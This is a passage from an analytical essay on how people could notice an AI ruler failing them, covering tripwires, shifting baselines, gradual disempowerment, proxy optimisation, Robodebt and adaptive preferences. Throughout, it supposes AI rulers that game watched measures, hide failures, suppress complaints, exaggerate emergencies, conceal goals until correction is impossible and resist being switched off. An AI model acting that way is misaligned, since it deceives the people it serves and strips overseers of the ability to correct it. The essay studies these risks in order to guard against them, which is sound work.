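The objection seriously weakens kept promises as evidence that a ruler governs well, but it applies much less to broken ones. If the grain is below the promised line, the residents have a reason to act, however many other promises the ruler has kept.

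Hart's work also suggests remedying this by giving the residents the right to decide whatever the text does not cover. They would then need only one short promise for all those matters, but it would be worth little if they could not enforce it or no longer knew how to run a mill.

### Promises that a good ruler might break

In an emergency, keeping a promise could do more harm than breaking it. Suppose the AI's mandate lapses at midnight on 31 December, and on 29 December a river floods a city where the AI runs the pumps and the evacuation. If it stops at midnight on the 31st, people will drown, but if it carries on, it will set off the tripwire, and people may mistake a justified breach for a failure.

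An exception for emergencies would solve this only if the ruler could not declare the emergency itself. Otherwise it could use the exception to escape the promise. The original text could let a named human assembly extend the mandate once, by 30 days, in a public vote before midnight. Whether the ruler had kept its promise would still be a yes-or-no question, and allowing only one extension would guard against a series of grants like Caesar's. A ruler that exaggerated a flood to win the vote would gain only 30 days.

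The flood might also stop the assembly from meeting. The text could let the ruler finish the rescue in that case and do nothing else. If the ruler kept the pumps running into January but also sent out new tax demands, everyone who received one would know that it had broken its promise.

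## Failures noticed too late

People can miss a slow decline under an AI ruler because their idea of normal can get worse along with their lives. A town that has written down how much grain its silo should hold can see when there is too little, but nobody writes down most of what people value, so they judge it by what they remember as normal. They can also notice a failure too late because the harm stays hidden, or does not begin, until they have lost the power to correct it.

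### How the sense of normal shifts

In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described what he called the shifting baseline syndrome. Each generation of fisheries scientists treated the fish stocks at the start of their own careers as normal and measured later losses from there. The next generation started from smaller stocks, so nobody noticed how much had disappeared over a century. Pauly wanted scientists to take old anecdotes more seriously, such as one about a colleague's grandfather, who fished for mackerel between Denmark and Sweden in the 1920s and was annoyed that bluefin tuna kept getting tangled in his nets.

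Pauly was writing about generations, but one person's sense of normal can shift within a few years. In 2019 Frances Moore of the University of California, Davis, and colleagues studied more than two billion Twitter posts from the continental United States, written between March 2014 and November 2016, and counted how many mentioned the weather in each county and week. People posted more about the weather when the temperature was unusual for the place and season. Because temperatures had changed more in some counties than in others, the researchers could estimate how long people kept mentioning an unusual temperature before it seemed normal. They found that people judged what was normal by roughly the last two to eight years.

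They also scored the mood of the posts. People who had stopped remarking on extreme temperatures still wrote more negatively during them, so they had got used to the conditions without minding them any less. Under an AI ruler, people might likewise suffer from a harm long after they had stopped remarking on it.

Twitter users are not typical of the population, and temperatures vary so much from week to week that a trend is easy to miss. People might remember something steadier, such as a train service, for longer. The study still gives a rough idea of how far back people look when nobody prompts them.

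### A decline of 2% a year

Suppose that 100 trains a week stop at a small town, and that an AI ruler cuts the service by 2% a year. The number of trains halves in about 35 years:

| Year | Trains a week | Change from five years earlier | Change from the first timetable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90 | −10% | −10% |
| 10 | 82 | −10% | −18% |
| 15 | 74 | −10% | −26% |
| 20 | 67 | −10% | −33% |
| 35 | 49 | −10% | −51% |

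Someone who compares the service with that of five years ago never sees a loss of more than about 10%, however long the decline continues. If the residents agreed to act on a 20% drop over five years, the ruler could still cut the service by 4% a year, halving it in 17 years, without reaching that threshold.

A resident who had kept the first timetable would notice the slower decline. If the threshold for raising an alarm were a 20% drop from that timetable, the service would reach it after 11 years.

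*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), a mathematical study of people who rely on an AI for advice, uses a fixed baseline for a similar purpose. It compares what a person could have achieved alone at the start with what they can expect now, and values both by their original goals. If it used their current goals instead, a person whose goals the AI had changed could appear to have lost nothing.

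A fixed baseline can also raise false alarms. For example, people might take fewer trains because they had moved closer to work. The residents would then need to vote on a new baseline, but they should keep the old one for comparison, because a ruler could otherwise hide a long decline behind a series of sensible revisions. They would also miss the loss of anything they had not thought to write down.

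### Losing influence while living well

People may forget to write down that they want to keep their influence over their society. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that they could lose this influence permanently through many small steps, without any AI seizing power or even wanting to.

The argument starts from the observation that markets, states and cultures serve people fairly well. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, but the systems also depend on people. About 60% of American GDP goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Governments need taxpayers, as well as soldiers and officials who will carry out orders. Even a harmful ideology needs living followers, which limits how much damage it can do to them.

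AI could remove companies' and governments' dependence on people. Companies that insisted on human workers and managers would lose business to those that did not, and countries would face similar pressure from their rivals. People would stop investing in skills that they expected AI to have soon, so human ability could decline even before AI took over the work. A government funded by taxes from AI companies would lose less by ignoring its citizens, and one with automated police would have less to fear from them.

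One system might protect people from another, but Kulveit and colleagues expect this to shift the problem to the system that protects them. If a state taxes AI companies and pays everyone a generous income, people can live well without jobs, but they depend on a state that no longer depends on them.

People might grow richer throughout this process. If their incomes grew by 3% a year while the economy grew by 10%, they would be about 2.4 times as rich after 30 years, but the economy would be 17 times as large. If they had started with 70% of all spending, their share would fall to about 10%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs.

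David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, told Rob Wiblin in an interview recorded in August 2025 that there might be a long period in which people lived comfortably and nothing made their position worse. He expected the frightening phase to come later, when the machine economy had grown so much that land or power became scarce.

An ordinary person could see some of these steps much better than others:

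| Step | What an ordinary person could see |
|---|---|
| AI takes over paid work | Job losses, including their own |
| The state lives on taxes from AI companies | That they pay less tax, but not how little the state now needs them |
| Officials follow AI advice | Almost nothing, because the same people sign the decisions |
| Living standards rise | The improvement, which they would welcome |
| Voters and customers lose influence | Complaints that go unanswered, as some always have |
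| Land, energy and food become unaffordable | Hunger and eviction |

When people lose their influence to a governing AI, the clearest signs come at the start and the end. Job losses come early, but people might regard them as a success if they have generous incomes. Hunger is unmistakable, but by the time it comes, people might have had no influence for decades.

Oil states are a partial test of Kulveit's argument. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares a state funded by AI to Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and asserts that most citizens of such states live in abject poverty. That is untrue of Saudi Arabia and Oman, but they fit the argument better than a poor country would, because their citizens can be comfortable and still have little say. Norway is a counterexample, because it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. A state can therefore keep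 serving its people when it depends less on their taxes. But Norway still needs its people's work, which an AI-run state might not.

### Would people really let it happen?

Critics doubt that people would be so passive. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include the feedback that makes things worse but leave out the public's reaction. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers did the same in the 1830s, and Hollywood's writers have since gone on strike over AI. Jedlička expects conflict between people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people who have lost theirs to it.

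This is a good reason to expect a public reaction to job loss, the first visible step, but it is less clear that the reaction would protect people's influence. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' effect was often short-lived. Workers could also win compensation and stop protesting, and the state would then be paying them while needing them no more than before. Jedlička adds that the conflict depends less on whether AI caused a layoff than on whom the public blames, so people might react strongly to the wrong cause.

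*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, also objects that even if nobody earned wages, some humans would still own the companies, and governments could tax AI income at more than 50%. Presidents and company heads would have truthful AI advisers to warn them if they were losing control, and are few enough to coordinate. Power would probably end up with a few humans. The notes estimate that scenarios in which all humans lose power, even though AI does what its developers intend, are about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

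This objection matters a great deal for predicting who will hold power, but less for how likely everyone else is to notice. A citizen whose vote no longer counts could hardly tell whether a president, an AI or nobody in particular was making the decisions.

Another argument in the notes is that there is less reason to work on a gradual problem now, because people would understand it better as it developed and could use powerful AI to help solve it. That would be true if the damage became visible in proportion to the loss of control. But if people grew richer while losing their means of resistance, waiting for clearer evidence would be a mistake.

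Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models how this could happen. People and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources. The AI's independence, θ, is the fraction of its output that it could produce without people, and x is the share of resources people need to live as well as they did before AI. If the AI does not care about people and they cannot threaten it, a bargain can leave both sides better off only if

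θ < 1 − x

If AI lets people produce five times as much from the same resources, they need only a fifth of those resources to live as before, so a bargain that maintains their standard of living is possible until the AI is 80% independent. If they can produce 50 times as much, the limit rises to 98%. Both figures assume that the share people need to live as before is also enough to keep human workers and institutions going. People could therefore do well for most of the transition and then find that no acceptable bargain remained. An AI with enough bargaining power could push them below their old standard of living sooner.

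The condition includes the AI's independence but not its ability. Mohseni assumes that independence will grow as AI improves, which may be wrong if new tasks for humans keep appearing. An AI might also care about people, or want nothing that they have and leave them alone. But within the model, rising incomes are weak evidence that people are safe.

People might still be able to vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, relies on politics to prevent the kinds of disempowerment that sharing out money cannot, on the grounds that people will keep the power to elect representatives and regulate AI. Duvenaud expects every party to promise more human control and then break the promise under pressure from competing states. Voters could notice a series of broken promises, but they might blame the politicians and elect others who would face the same pressure.

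### Attempts to measure lost influence

If people cannot feel their influence shrinking, it might still be possible to measure the loss. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose tracking which groups can settle a decision, the size of the smallest such groups, and who belongs to them.

In a council of five that decides by majority, any three members can settle a vote, which makes ten possible groups. If an AI takes one seat, only four of those groups still consist entirely of humans. If it takes a second seat, one does, and after a third, none. The first seat therefore removes six of the ten groups that could decide without an AI, though a resident might think that humans had lost a fifth of their power.

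Residents could do this count themselves if the seats were public, but it would miss any options an AI had left off the agenda. Boudreaux considers such omissions the subtlest way of losing control. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), he suggests watching how often humans override an AI's recommendations and how much time they have to decide. He also warns that there may be no clear moment when control is lost, and that losing it might feel like a relief.

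Individual users provide some evidence of this. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined conversations with AI that users had rated, looking for exchanges that could distort a person's beliefs, values or actions. All three kinds of exchange became more common up to November 2025, when about 5% of the conversations showed a mild potential to distort beliefs. Anthropic, summarising the research, reports that users tended to rate potentially disempowering conversations favourably at the time, but poorly when they seemed to have acted on them. They often noticed the problem only after doing something they regretted. This evidence concerns private advice, and a society might be quicker or slower to notice a loss of political influence.

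### New Zealand from 1769 to 1872

Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, uses the colonisation of New Zealand as a precedent for losing control gradually. In 1769 Māori were the only people there, but by 1872 the British had much of the power to decide the country's future. The essay builds on a story by the AI researcher Paul Christiano about systems that pursue easily measured goals.

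In Clarke's account, each tribe gained from selling land for guns and tools, because tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars. But the sales brought in more settlers, who weakened all the tribes. Most early contact was peaceful, trade made Māori better off, and about 540 chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi in 1840. Once the British were established, they broke agreements, confiscated land and went to war.

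The outline is right, but some details are wrong. Tribes paid for most of their muskets with flax and food, and the worst of the Musket Wars were over before the large land sales began. In the treaty's English text the chiefs gave up sovereignty, but in the Māori text, which nearly all of them signed, they granted the British a right of government and kept full authority over their own lands. Many therefore had not agreed to the handover that the British later enforced.

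Some Māori noticed the danger early. Hōne Heke, a northern chief who had signed the treaty, had the British flagstaff at Kororāreka cut down in 1844. In 1848 the British bought a large part of the South Island, which Clarke puts at over 30% of the country, from the Ngāi Tahu tribe for £2,000. They did not set aside the land they had promised the tribe, and one of its leaders, Matiaha Tiramōrehu, protested in writing in 1849. In 1858, around the time settlers came to outnumber Māori, several tribes chose a king to unite them and stop further land sales. British troops invaded the king's territory in 1863.

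The case therefore supports Clarke's claim that deals that are each sensible can add up to a general loss of control, but not the idea that nobody foresees it. Different people foresaw it at different times, and by the time enough of them acted together, the settlers had an army. The loss was also not quite permanent, since Ngāi Tahu reached a settlement with the government in 1998, almost 150 years after Tiramōrehu's protest.

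Māori could at least watch the ships arrive and count the settlers. An AI ruler could take over decisions inside ministries that looked the same as before, so people would probably notice their loss of power later than Māori did.

### Three dates

Whether people notice in time depends on when the harm begins, when it becomes visible and when correction becomes impossible. The dates can fall in different orders:

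| Order of events | Example | Does a tripwire on the harm help? |
|---|---|---|
| Harm begins → harm becomes visible → correction becomes impossible | The ruler cuts off a district's heat while engineers can still restore it | Yes, if people act quickly enough |
| Harm begins → correction becomes impossible → harm becomes visible | People lose influence for decades and then cannot afford food | No |
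| Correction becomes impossible → harm begins → harm becomes visible | The ruler hides its goals until nobody can stop it | No |

Even in the first case, people need time to respond. A tripwire helps only if

date the tripwire is set off + time needed to act < date correction becomes impossible

Suppose that people could run the railway without the ruler for 18 years, after which too few trained staff would remain. With the service falling by 2% a year, a tripwire measured from the first timetable would give them these margins:

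| Drop that sets off the tripwire | When it happens | Time left to act |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | After 5 years | 13 years |
| 20% | After 11 years | 7 years |
| 30% | After nearly 18 years | 4 months |
| 40% | After 25 years | None (7 years too late) |

If the residents needed two years to organise a takeover, 20% and 30% tripwires would both detect the decline, but only the 20% one would do so in time. Because the residents would rarely know the final date in advance, they would have a reason to choose a low threshold and accept more false alarms.

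Clarke sees a similar problem with the speed of events. If they move too fast, the first warning may be the catastrophe itself, and if they move too slowly, people may get no warning or ignore the ones they get. Clarke guesses that faster change is worse on balance, because institutions respond slowly even when people are alarmed.

When people lose the ability to correct a governing AI before any harm is visible, that loss is the only sign of failure they can watch for. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts survivors as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to restore it. The AI's refusal or people's lost skills could prevent correction, and RAND's Boudreaux points to another obstacle, the cost of removing AI systems from all the institutions that had come to rely on them.

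Mohseni recommends tracking how much AI still depends on people for what it needs, and binding AI systems to terms for the future while people can still halt the transition. Any later agreement would reflect the AI's greater power. An ordinary person could not measure an AI's dependence on human labour, but could see some signs of it, such as whether power stations and chip factories still employed anyone.

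People could also choose a school closing as a tripwire. Clarke expects society to close most human medical schools once AI has replaced most doctors. Every applicant would notice. If the last graduates were 30 and worked until 65, some human doctors would remain for another 35 years. People would have decades to reopen the schools, but they would have to decide to reopen them while the AI's hospitals were treating them better than human doctors ever had.

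## Failures that look like success

An AI ruler could be failing people even while they see improvement. It could put all its effort into the things people watch, control what they hear about everyone else's lives, or change what they want until they approve of whatever it does. People who judged it by its results would then have no reason to remove it.

### Effort goes where people look

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model of workers who have several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. In one of their examples, teachers who are paid by their pupils' test scores spend more time on what the tests cover and less on encouraging curiosity and clear thinking. Holmström and Milgrom showed that an employer can sometimes do better by paying a fixed wage, even when one of the tasks is easy to measure.

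Suppose an AI ruler manages a city's food supply, which everyone can see, and tests its water for slow poisons, which nobody can see. It can use up to 100 teams. The benefit from each job is ten times the square root of the number of teams assigned to it, so each extra team helps less than the one before. If people reward neither job, the ruler assigns 36 teams to each. If they reward it for improving the food supply, it assigns all 100 to food.

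| | Teams on food | Teams on water | Benefit from food | Benefit from water | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward | 36 | 36 | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Reward for food | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

People would be a sixth worse off, even though the ruler was working harder than before. But they would see the food supply improve by two-thirds and would probably be delighted.

The example assumes that the ruler would test the water without being rewarded for it. If it didn't care about the water, people would lose nothing by rewarding it for food.

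A tripwire distorts the ruler's effort less than a reward does, because it requires only a minimum. If people would remove the ruler when the benefit from food fell below 60, the ruler could meet that standard with 36 teams and would gain nothing by moving more teams from water to food. But if a drought made deliveries harder, so that the same standard took 72 teams, the ruler could meet it by abandoning the water tests, and people would think it had handled the drought well.

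### When everything measurable improves

The first part of "What failure looks like" (2019), an essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, describes a similar shift across a whole society. Developers can most easily train AI for goals they can measure quickly, because they can try many approaches and keep the ones that score well. Training a system to persuade people is easier than training it to help them find out what is true, and reducing reported crime is easier than preventing crime.

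At first the measured result and the real one improve together. Later, the easiest way for a system that runs the police to make people feel safer may be to hide its own failures and suppress complaints. Christiano expected people to notice some of these problems and respond with better measures and new rules. That would work until society became too complicated for them to understand what was going wrong. He thought most people might never agree that things had gone wrong.

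Critics replied that people with fairly trustworthy AI would use it to find and reverse such damage, so society would not stay long between recovery and complete loss of control. This seems plausible for harms that somebody thinks to ask about. Such investigations would help less if the AI conducting them had also learned to give whatever answers people rated highly.

A measure can also leave out something important without causing a disaster. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, examines when it does cause one, using "proxy" for a simplified measure that stands in for what people really value. In one of his examples, people care equally about happiness and beauty but may be able to measure only happiness. Neither can fall below 0, and limited resources mean that

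2^happiness + 2^beauty ≤ 20

Suppose that both start at 3. An AI told to maximise happiness might use up the idle resources first and then start taking them from beauty:

| | Happiness | Beauty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| Idle resources used up | 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| Beauty cut to 2 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| Beauty cut to 1 | 4.17 | 1.00 | 5.17 |
| Beauty cut to 0 | 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

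People who checked early would rightly conclude that the policy was working. But by the last step, the AI is giving up one unit of beauty for 0.08 units of happiness, because its instructions give it no reason to keep any beauty.

Neth builds on an earlier proof that maximising a proxy eventually drives everything it omits to the lowest possible level, provided that the included and omitted goods all compete for the same resources. Whether this leaves people worse off depends partly on where they started. For example, if happiness and beauty both start at 2, maximising the proxy raises their total from 4 to 4.25. If the omitted good matters little enough, maximising the proxy may be the best policy. People end up worse off when they already have a fair amount of something the proxy omits and no gain elsewhere could make up for losing all of it. Maximising a simple measure is therefore more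 dangerous for people who already live tolerably well than for people who have little to lose.

The proof shows what happens in the long run, but not how soon the damage would come. One simple remedy Neth considers is to let the AI maximise the proxy and stop it when life gets worse. But people would have to know whether life as a whole was getting better or worse, and they usually turn to proxies because they find that hard to judge. In the example, someone who could see only happiness would never want to stop the AI. The damage might also come late or have another cause, and the AI might not let people switch it off.

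### Robodebt

A ruler can also look successful to the public when it harms other people and the public hears about them mainly from the ruler. China's officials looked successful for a time by filing false harvest reports. In Australia's more recent Robodebt scheme, an automated system harmed people in a country with a free press.

Australia bases many benefits on what people earn each fortnight. The Department of Human Services piloted the scheme in 2015 and ran it at full scale from September 2016. The scheme compared the earnings people had declared with the annual figures their employers had sent to the tax office. If the figures differed, the person received a letter telling them to explain the difference online. If they did not reply or could not explain it, the system spread the employer's figure evenly, often over the whole year, and treated anything above what they had declared as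 hidden income.

Suppose that a student earned A$26,000 by working for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half, truthfully declaring no income. The system would calculate

A$26,000 ÷ 26 fortnights = A$1,000 a fortnight

It would treat the student as having hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. The department would then demand repayment, often with a 10% penalty. In its own 2014 analysis, the department had found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts staff worked out by hand, according to a summary from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

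An overview by the Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), explains why so many people failed to clear themselves. The department deliberately left its compliance team's telephone number off the letters to force people online. It asked about earnings from up to five years earlier, although its website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some letters went to old addresses. Some people confirmed that the annual figure was correct without knowing that the system would then average it. Staff had previously reviewed about 20,000 files a year, while the new system sent 20,000 letters a week.

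The government eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.75 billion. *Accountability and justice* puts the number of people with false debts at about 433,000, while the BBC's *Robodebt* reports that the scheme affected more than half a million. Some people sold their cars or took out loans to pay. Information Age's *Crude and cruel* reports that the debts contributed to the suicides of two young men, and that the Royal Commission was confident there had been other such tragedies.

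### Three years of complaints

The victims saw the harm as soon as they learned of the debt, though some heard of it first from a debt collector. Many could not tell whether they had made a mistake themselves, but the press soon showed them how many others were in the same position. By December 2016 newspapers and social media were full of such cases, and the main association of welfare charities had written to the minister to explain what was wrong with averaging. The government still took almost three more years to stop:

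| Date | Event | Months since full launch |
|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | The scheme starts at full scale | 0 |
| December 2016 | The media report false debts across the country | 3 |
| April 2017 | The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, accepts the scheme's rules | 7 |
| August 2018 | A law firm's draft advice rejects averaging, and officials never act on it | 23 |
| September 2019 | The government's senior legal adviser also rejects it | 36 |
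| November 2019 | The government stops raising debts from averages alone | 38 |
| May 2020 | The government promises refunds | 44 |

Ministers responded to the early complaints by attacking the critics and insisting that the government was recovering taxpayers' money from the undeserving. One minister's office released information about people who had complained, and the Royal Commission inferred that this was largely why such stories became rarer. To someone who had never received a letter, the scheme could easily look like a success. The government had promised that the package containing the scheme would save A$1.7 billion over five years, but the savings were never that large.

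People who appealed had a better chance of having their debts corrected. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports 431 cases in which a tribunal was not satisfied that averaged debts were accurate, and 114 in which it accepted averaging. When the department lost, it recalculated that person's debt as directed and went on averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, so other victims could not easily learn that someone had already won with the same argument.

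An AI ruler could do this much more smoothly. It could apologise and resolve every complaint within an hour, satisfying everyone who complained, while it kept billing those who had not. People would have less reason to compare their bills the more quickly and politely it responded.

### Whether automation hid the suffering

Niu (2026) argues in *The Chancellor Trap* that the automated system insulated Australia's Cabinet from the effects of its own policy. The title refers to the ministers of imperial China, who could control an emperor by controlling the information that reached him. Niu thinks the system filtered out evidence of the suffering so well that the government continued the policy long after complaints would have overwhelmed a human bureaucracy.

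The evidence supports only part of this. Automation let the department pursue people much faster than its staff could have, usually without anyone examining their files. But ministers could read about the victims in the newspapers within months. People also did much of the concealing. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled another department while the proposal for Cabinet was being prepared, and that a second official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman.

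It found no corrupt conduct by the four other people it investigated, including Scott Morrison, who had taken the proposal to Cabinet as minister. AAP's *Grossly disappointing* reports that it blamed departmental shortcomings for his failure to realise that the departments' advice was misleading. This fits Niu's argument that rulers depend on whoever prepares their papers, though here officials had prepared them. But a later minister, Stuart Robert, defended the scheme with statistics he knew could not be right, according to a Royal Commission finding quoted in the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*.

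Niu also looked for a wider pattern in ten rich democracies between 2016 and 2024. When a country put more of its public services online, a public database became less likely to record any AI failure there the following year. In the main estimate, a rise of 0.1 on a 0-to-1 scale of online services went with a fall of about 10 percentage points in that likelihood. The estimate is imprecise and rests on only 80 observations. Niu accepts that these countries may have had fewer failures, since the database could look the same whether a government solved its problems or hid them.

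The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended that the tribunal's successor publish important decisions of this kind, that independent experts be able to examine the rules automated systems follow, and that front-line staff have better ways to report problems. Published decisions would probably help ordinary people most, because someone with a false debt could learn that others had them too, without having to understand the system that produced them.

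### Learning to want less

Robodebt's victims knew they did not want the bills. A ruler would be even safer if people stopped minding what it did to them. Philosophers speak of adaptive preferences when people stop wanting something because they cannot have it. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster used the fable of a fox that cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster contrasted the fox, which changes its mind without choosing to or noticing, with someone who deliberately trains himself to want less, as a Stoic might.

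Amartya Sen gave an example of hardship that people no longer notice. In 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, researchers asked widows and widowers in Singur, near Calcutta, about their health. Of the widowers, 48.5% said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of the widows, although widows were generally more deprived. Sen concluded that deprived people's reports about their own lives can be badly misleading. This is a serious problem for unaided observation, because people can misjudge even their own lives, which they ought to know best.

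The philosopher Martha Nussbaum discussed Indian women who had long accepted unequal pay or violent husbands as the way things were. She did not think every such adaptation was harmful, since someone who gives up hope of becoming an opera singer may be better off for it. To tell the cases apart, she proposed a list of things everyone should be able to do, such as live a life of normal length, move about freely and take part in politics. Under her proposal, a government should be responsible for whether people can do these things, even if they say they are satisfied without them.

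### Contentment in *Brave New World*

Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932) describes a society that would set off almost none of the tripwires discussed so far. The World State grows its citizens in bottles, trains each caste to like its work, and hands out soma, a drug that removes any remaining unhappiness. Nobody goes hungry and hardly anyone wants to leave. The state shaped its citizens' preferences on purpose, so they are not strictly adaptive preferences in Elster's sense, but the citizens' approval is just as poor a guide to how well the state treats them.

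The citizens could observe a few signs of trouble. They die at about sixty, and the state exiles people who think too independently to islands. Neither disturbs them much. It takes an outsider, John, who grew up on a reservation reading Shakespeare, to object and claim the right to be unhappy. When he tries to free a group of workers by throwing their soma out of a window, they attack him.

Their anger is a good argument for leaving them alone. They are happy and have not asked for help, and John would have to make them miserable for the sake of values they do not share. Overriding contented people for their own good is paternalism, and rulers have often justified their power by saying that their subjects could not judge their own interests. An AI ruler could use the same argument to dismiss anyone who complained.

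Nussbaum would protect people's ability to choose without choosing for them. A person may fast, for example, but should be able to eat. A rescuer who took this view would keep soma available, open the islands to anyone curious about them, and stop conditioning children. That is much less paternalistic than John's approach, although it would still override adults who wanted the conditioning to continue. It would also do little for people the state had already conditioned not to want a choice.

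Before handing over power, people could instead list the changes in themselves that should count as a failure, which might include being drugged through their rations. They would make the list while they could still object to such changes, but they might also bind their descendants to their own prejudices. Many men in 1800, for example, would have listed votes for women.

### Approval of AI that misleads

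*Who's in Charge?*, the study of how AI can distort people's beliefs, values and actions, gives some evidence about whether people approve of an AI that misleads them. The researchers used Anthropic's AI model Claude to classify 1.5 million conversations people had with it between 12 and 19 December 2025. Severe cases were rare. About one conversation in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, for instance because Claude confirmed that the person was the target of a conspiracy. At 100 million conversations a day, that would still be about 76,000 such conversations.

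About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software. In about one conversation in 2,100, the user seemed to have adopted a false belief.

Users liked such conversations until they acted on them, according to a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. But users who had come to believe something false still gave a thumbs up more often than average. They may have had nothing to regret yet, whereas someone who lost a friend after sending a message drafted by an AI can see the bad result.

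The ratings came only from people who chose to give them, and the researchers could not see how the same people would have rated a more honest answer. Claude also did the classifying, though in a test it usually came close to human judgements. Still, the ratings are a reason not to use satisfaction to judge whether an AI serves people well.

An AI can also change opinions on purpose. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants talked to one of 19 AI models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues, and then rated their agreement from 0 to 100. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model and instructions moved people by about 16 points on average, and by about 26 points if they had started out opposed. More than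 a third of the effect remained a month later.

The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information, and the methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Participants had agreed to take part in a study. In ordinary life, many would have ignored the argument or heard the other side, but an AI ruler might be able to suppress opposing arguments.

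But these were opinions about policy, which few people can test against their own experience. An AI could probably persuade many people that a tax was fair, though it would have much more trouble persuading hungry people that they had eaten. Persuasion would help a ruler most on questions people cannot settle for themselves, such as whether the next province is better off or whether the water is safe.

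## Harms with no human witness

Some of an AI ruler's possible victims could not complain the way hungry people can. They might be animals, software that has experiences, or people who never came to exist. People could miss harm to these victims even if they saw everything around them, reacted promptly and heard no lies.

### Surgery on newborn babies

Until the mid-1980s, doctors commonly operated on newborn babies without anaesthetic, even for open-heart surgery. They often gave the babies only a drug to keep them still (McGrath, 2013, *Why is pain in children ignored?*). The drug also stopped the babies from flinching or crying, the main signs by which anyone in the room could have recognised pain.

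Jill Lawson discovered that surgeons at a children's hospital in Washington had operated on her son Jeffrey in this way in 1985. She wrote dozens of letters and received condescending refusals until *The Washington Post* published her story, which appalled the public. After the publicity and a review of the evidence in 1987, the American Academy of Pediatrics declared such operations unethical, according to Marginal Revolution's *What Did We Learn From Torturing Babies?* (2025).

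The case is partly encouraging, because ordinary people judged better than many specialists once they knew the facts. But they already cared about babies and had heard them cry. The philosopher Jonathan Birch, in 80,000 Hours' *Jonathan Birch on the edge cases of sentience and why they matter*, treats the case as a warning about overconfidence in judging sentience, the capacity to feel. People could make the same mistake about beings they find much harder to understand.

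### Why every society may be doing something terrible

The philosopher Evan Williams thinks moral catastrophes are normal. In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015), he defines one as serious, large-scale wrongdoing that many members of a society share in, with harm closer to death or slavery than to an insult. He argues that present-day Western societies are probably committing one without knowing it.

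His first argument is historical. Almost every earlier society persecuted people for their sex, race or religion, exploited foreigners or tortured prisoners, and many of those responsible sincerely thought they were right. The Romans considered themselves civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice, yet they kept slaves and crucified people. Like the Romans, people today know how much their values have improved but can't tell how much improvement is still needed.

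The second argument is that there are many ways to go wrong. Suppose that someone is 95% sure that each of 15 practices, such as imprisonment or the treatment of animals, is not a moral catastrophe. If the judgements are independent, the chance that all 15 are correct is

0.95¹⁵ ≈ 46%

If 15 practices each have an independent 5% chance of being a catastrophe, there is a 54% chance that at least one is. Williams considers this estimate conservative, partly because some errors exclude each other. For example, a society cannot punish the same crimes both too harshly and too leniently. If all 15 errors excluded each other, the chance of a catastrophe would be 75% (15 × 5%). But if a single flaw in people's moral thinking would produce either all 15 errors or none, the chance would be only 5%.

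A moral relativist would reject both arguments, because relativism recognises no standard beyond a society's own beliefs by which the whole society could be mistaken. Others would say that an honest mistake is not wrongdoing. Williams answers that a sincere Nazi still lived a terrible life, even if sincerity reduces the punishment he deserves.

Williams thinks the present generation is unlikely to be the first to get everything right. Such a generation would probably have parents who got nearly everything right, and his own parents grew up when Americans took racial segregation for granted.

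He recommends faster moral and scientific inquiry, and institutions that people can change quickly. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Are we in the midst of an ongoing moral catastrophe?* (2019) objects that if people could be wrong about anything, they could also be wrong about these remedies. Revolutionaries with new moral certainties have led societies into disaster, and rigid constitutions exist partly to stop them. The essay suggests relying on people's firmest moral beliefs, such as the importance of preventing suffering.

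Williams's argument also gives no way to choose which tripwire to add, because it does not identify the wrong. Slaves ran away and rebelled, which shows that they knew something was wrong long before their owners admitted it. A society could have caught many of the wrongs on Williams's list by letting everyone raise the alarm, including people without power, but this works only when the victims can speak.

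### How a tripwire inherits blind spots

Suppose the free men of a Roman town had written tripwires for an AI ruler, agreeing to remove it if, for example, it enslaved a citizen or let the grain run out. If it had instead doubled the number of foreign slaves, they would have seen the new slaves in the market and concluded that the town was prospering. The harm would have been traceable to the ruler and visible in time for them to act, but they would have done nothing because it was not on their list.

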